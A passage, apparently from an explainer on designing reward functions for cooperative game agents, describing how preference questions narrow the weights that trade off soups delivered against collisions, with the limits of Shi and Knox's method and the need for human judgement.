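If they also prefer five soups with six collisions to four with two, then $w_c<w_s/4$. If a soup earns 20 points, the penalty for a collision must therefore be between 2.5 and 5 points. Each new question is chosen to remove a large part of the remaining range, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

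This efficiency relies on correct answers. No question can have an answer that contradicts earlier ones, so a careless answer can exclude the right weights without any later sign of a mistake. The framework also assumes that a weighted sum can express what the person wants. Shi and Knox give proofs and algorithms but no experiment, so their work does not show whether designers would produce better rewards with the method.

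All these methods need human judgements, but nobody has to play the game. Trained agents can produce the clips, and the imaginary results need no game, so a designer can use them for a new kitchen that nobody has played in. Someone still has to say whether an extra soup is worth a few collisions, because the simulator can count both but can't measure how much people mind the collisions. Ideally, that person would be one of the agent's future partners, though even they may judge a collision differently when they watch it than when the agent walks into them.
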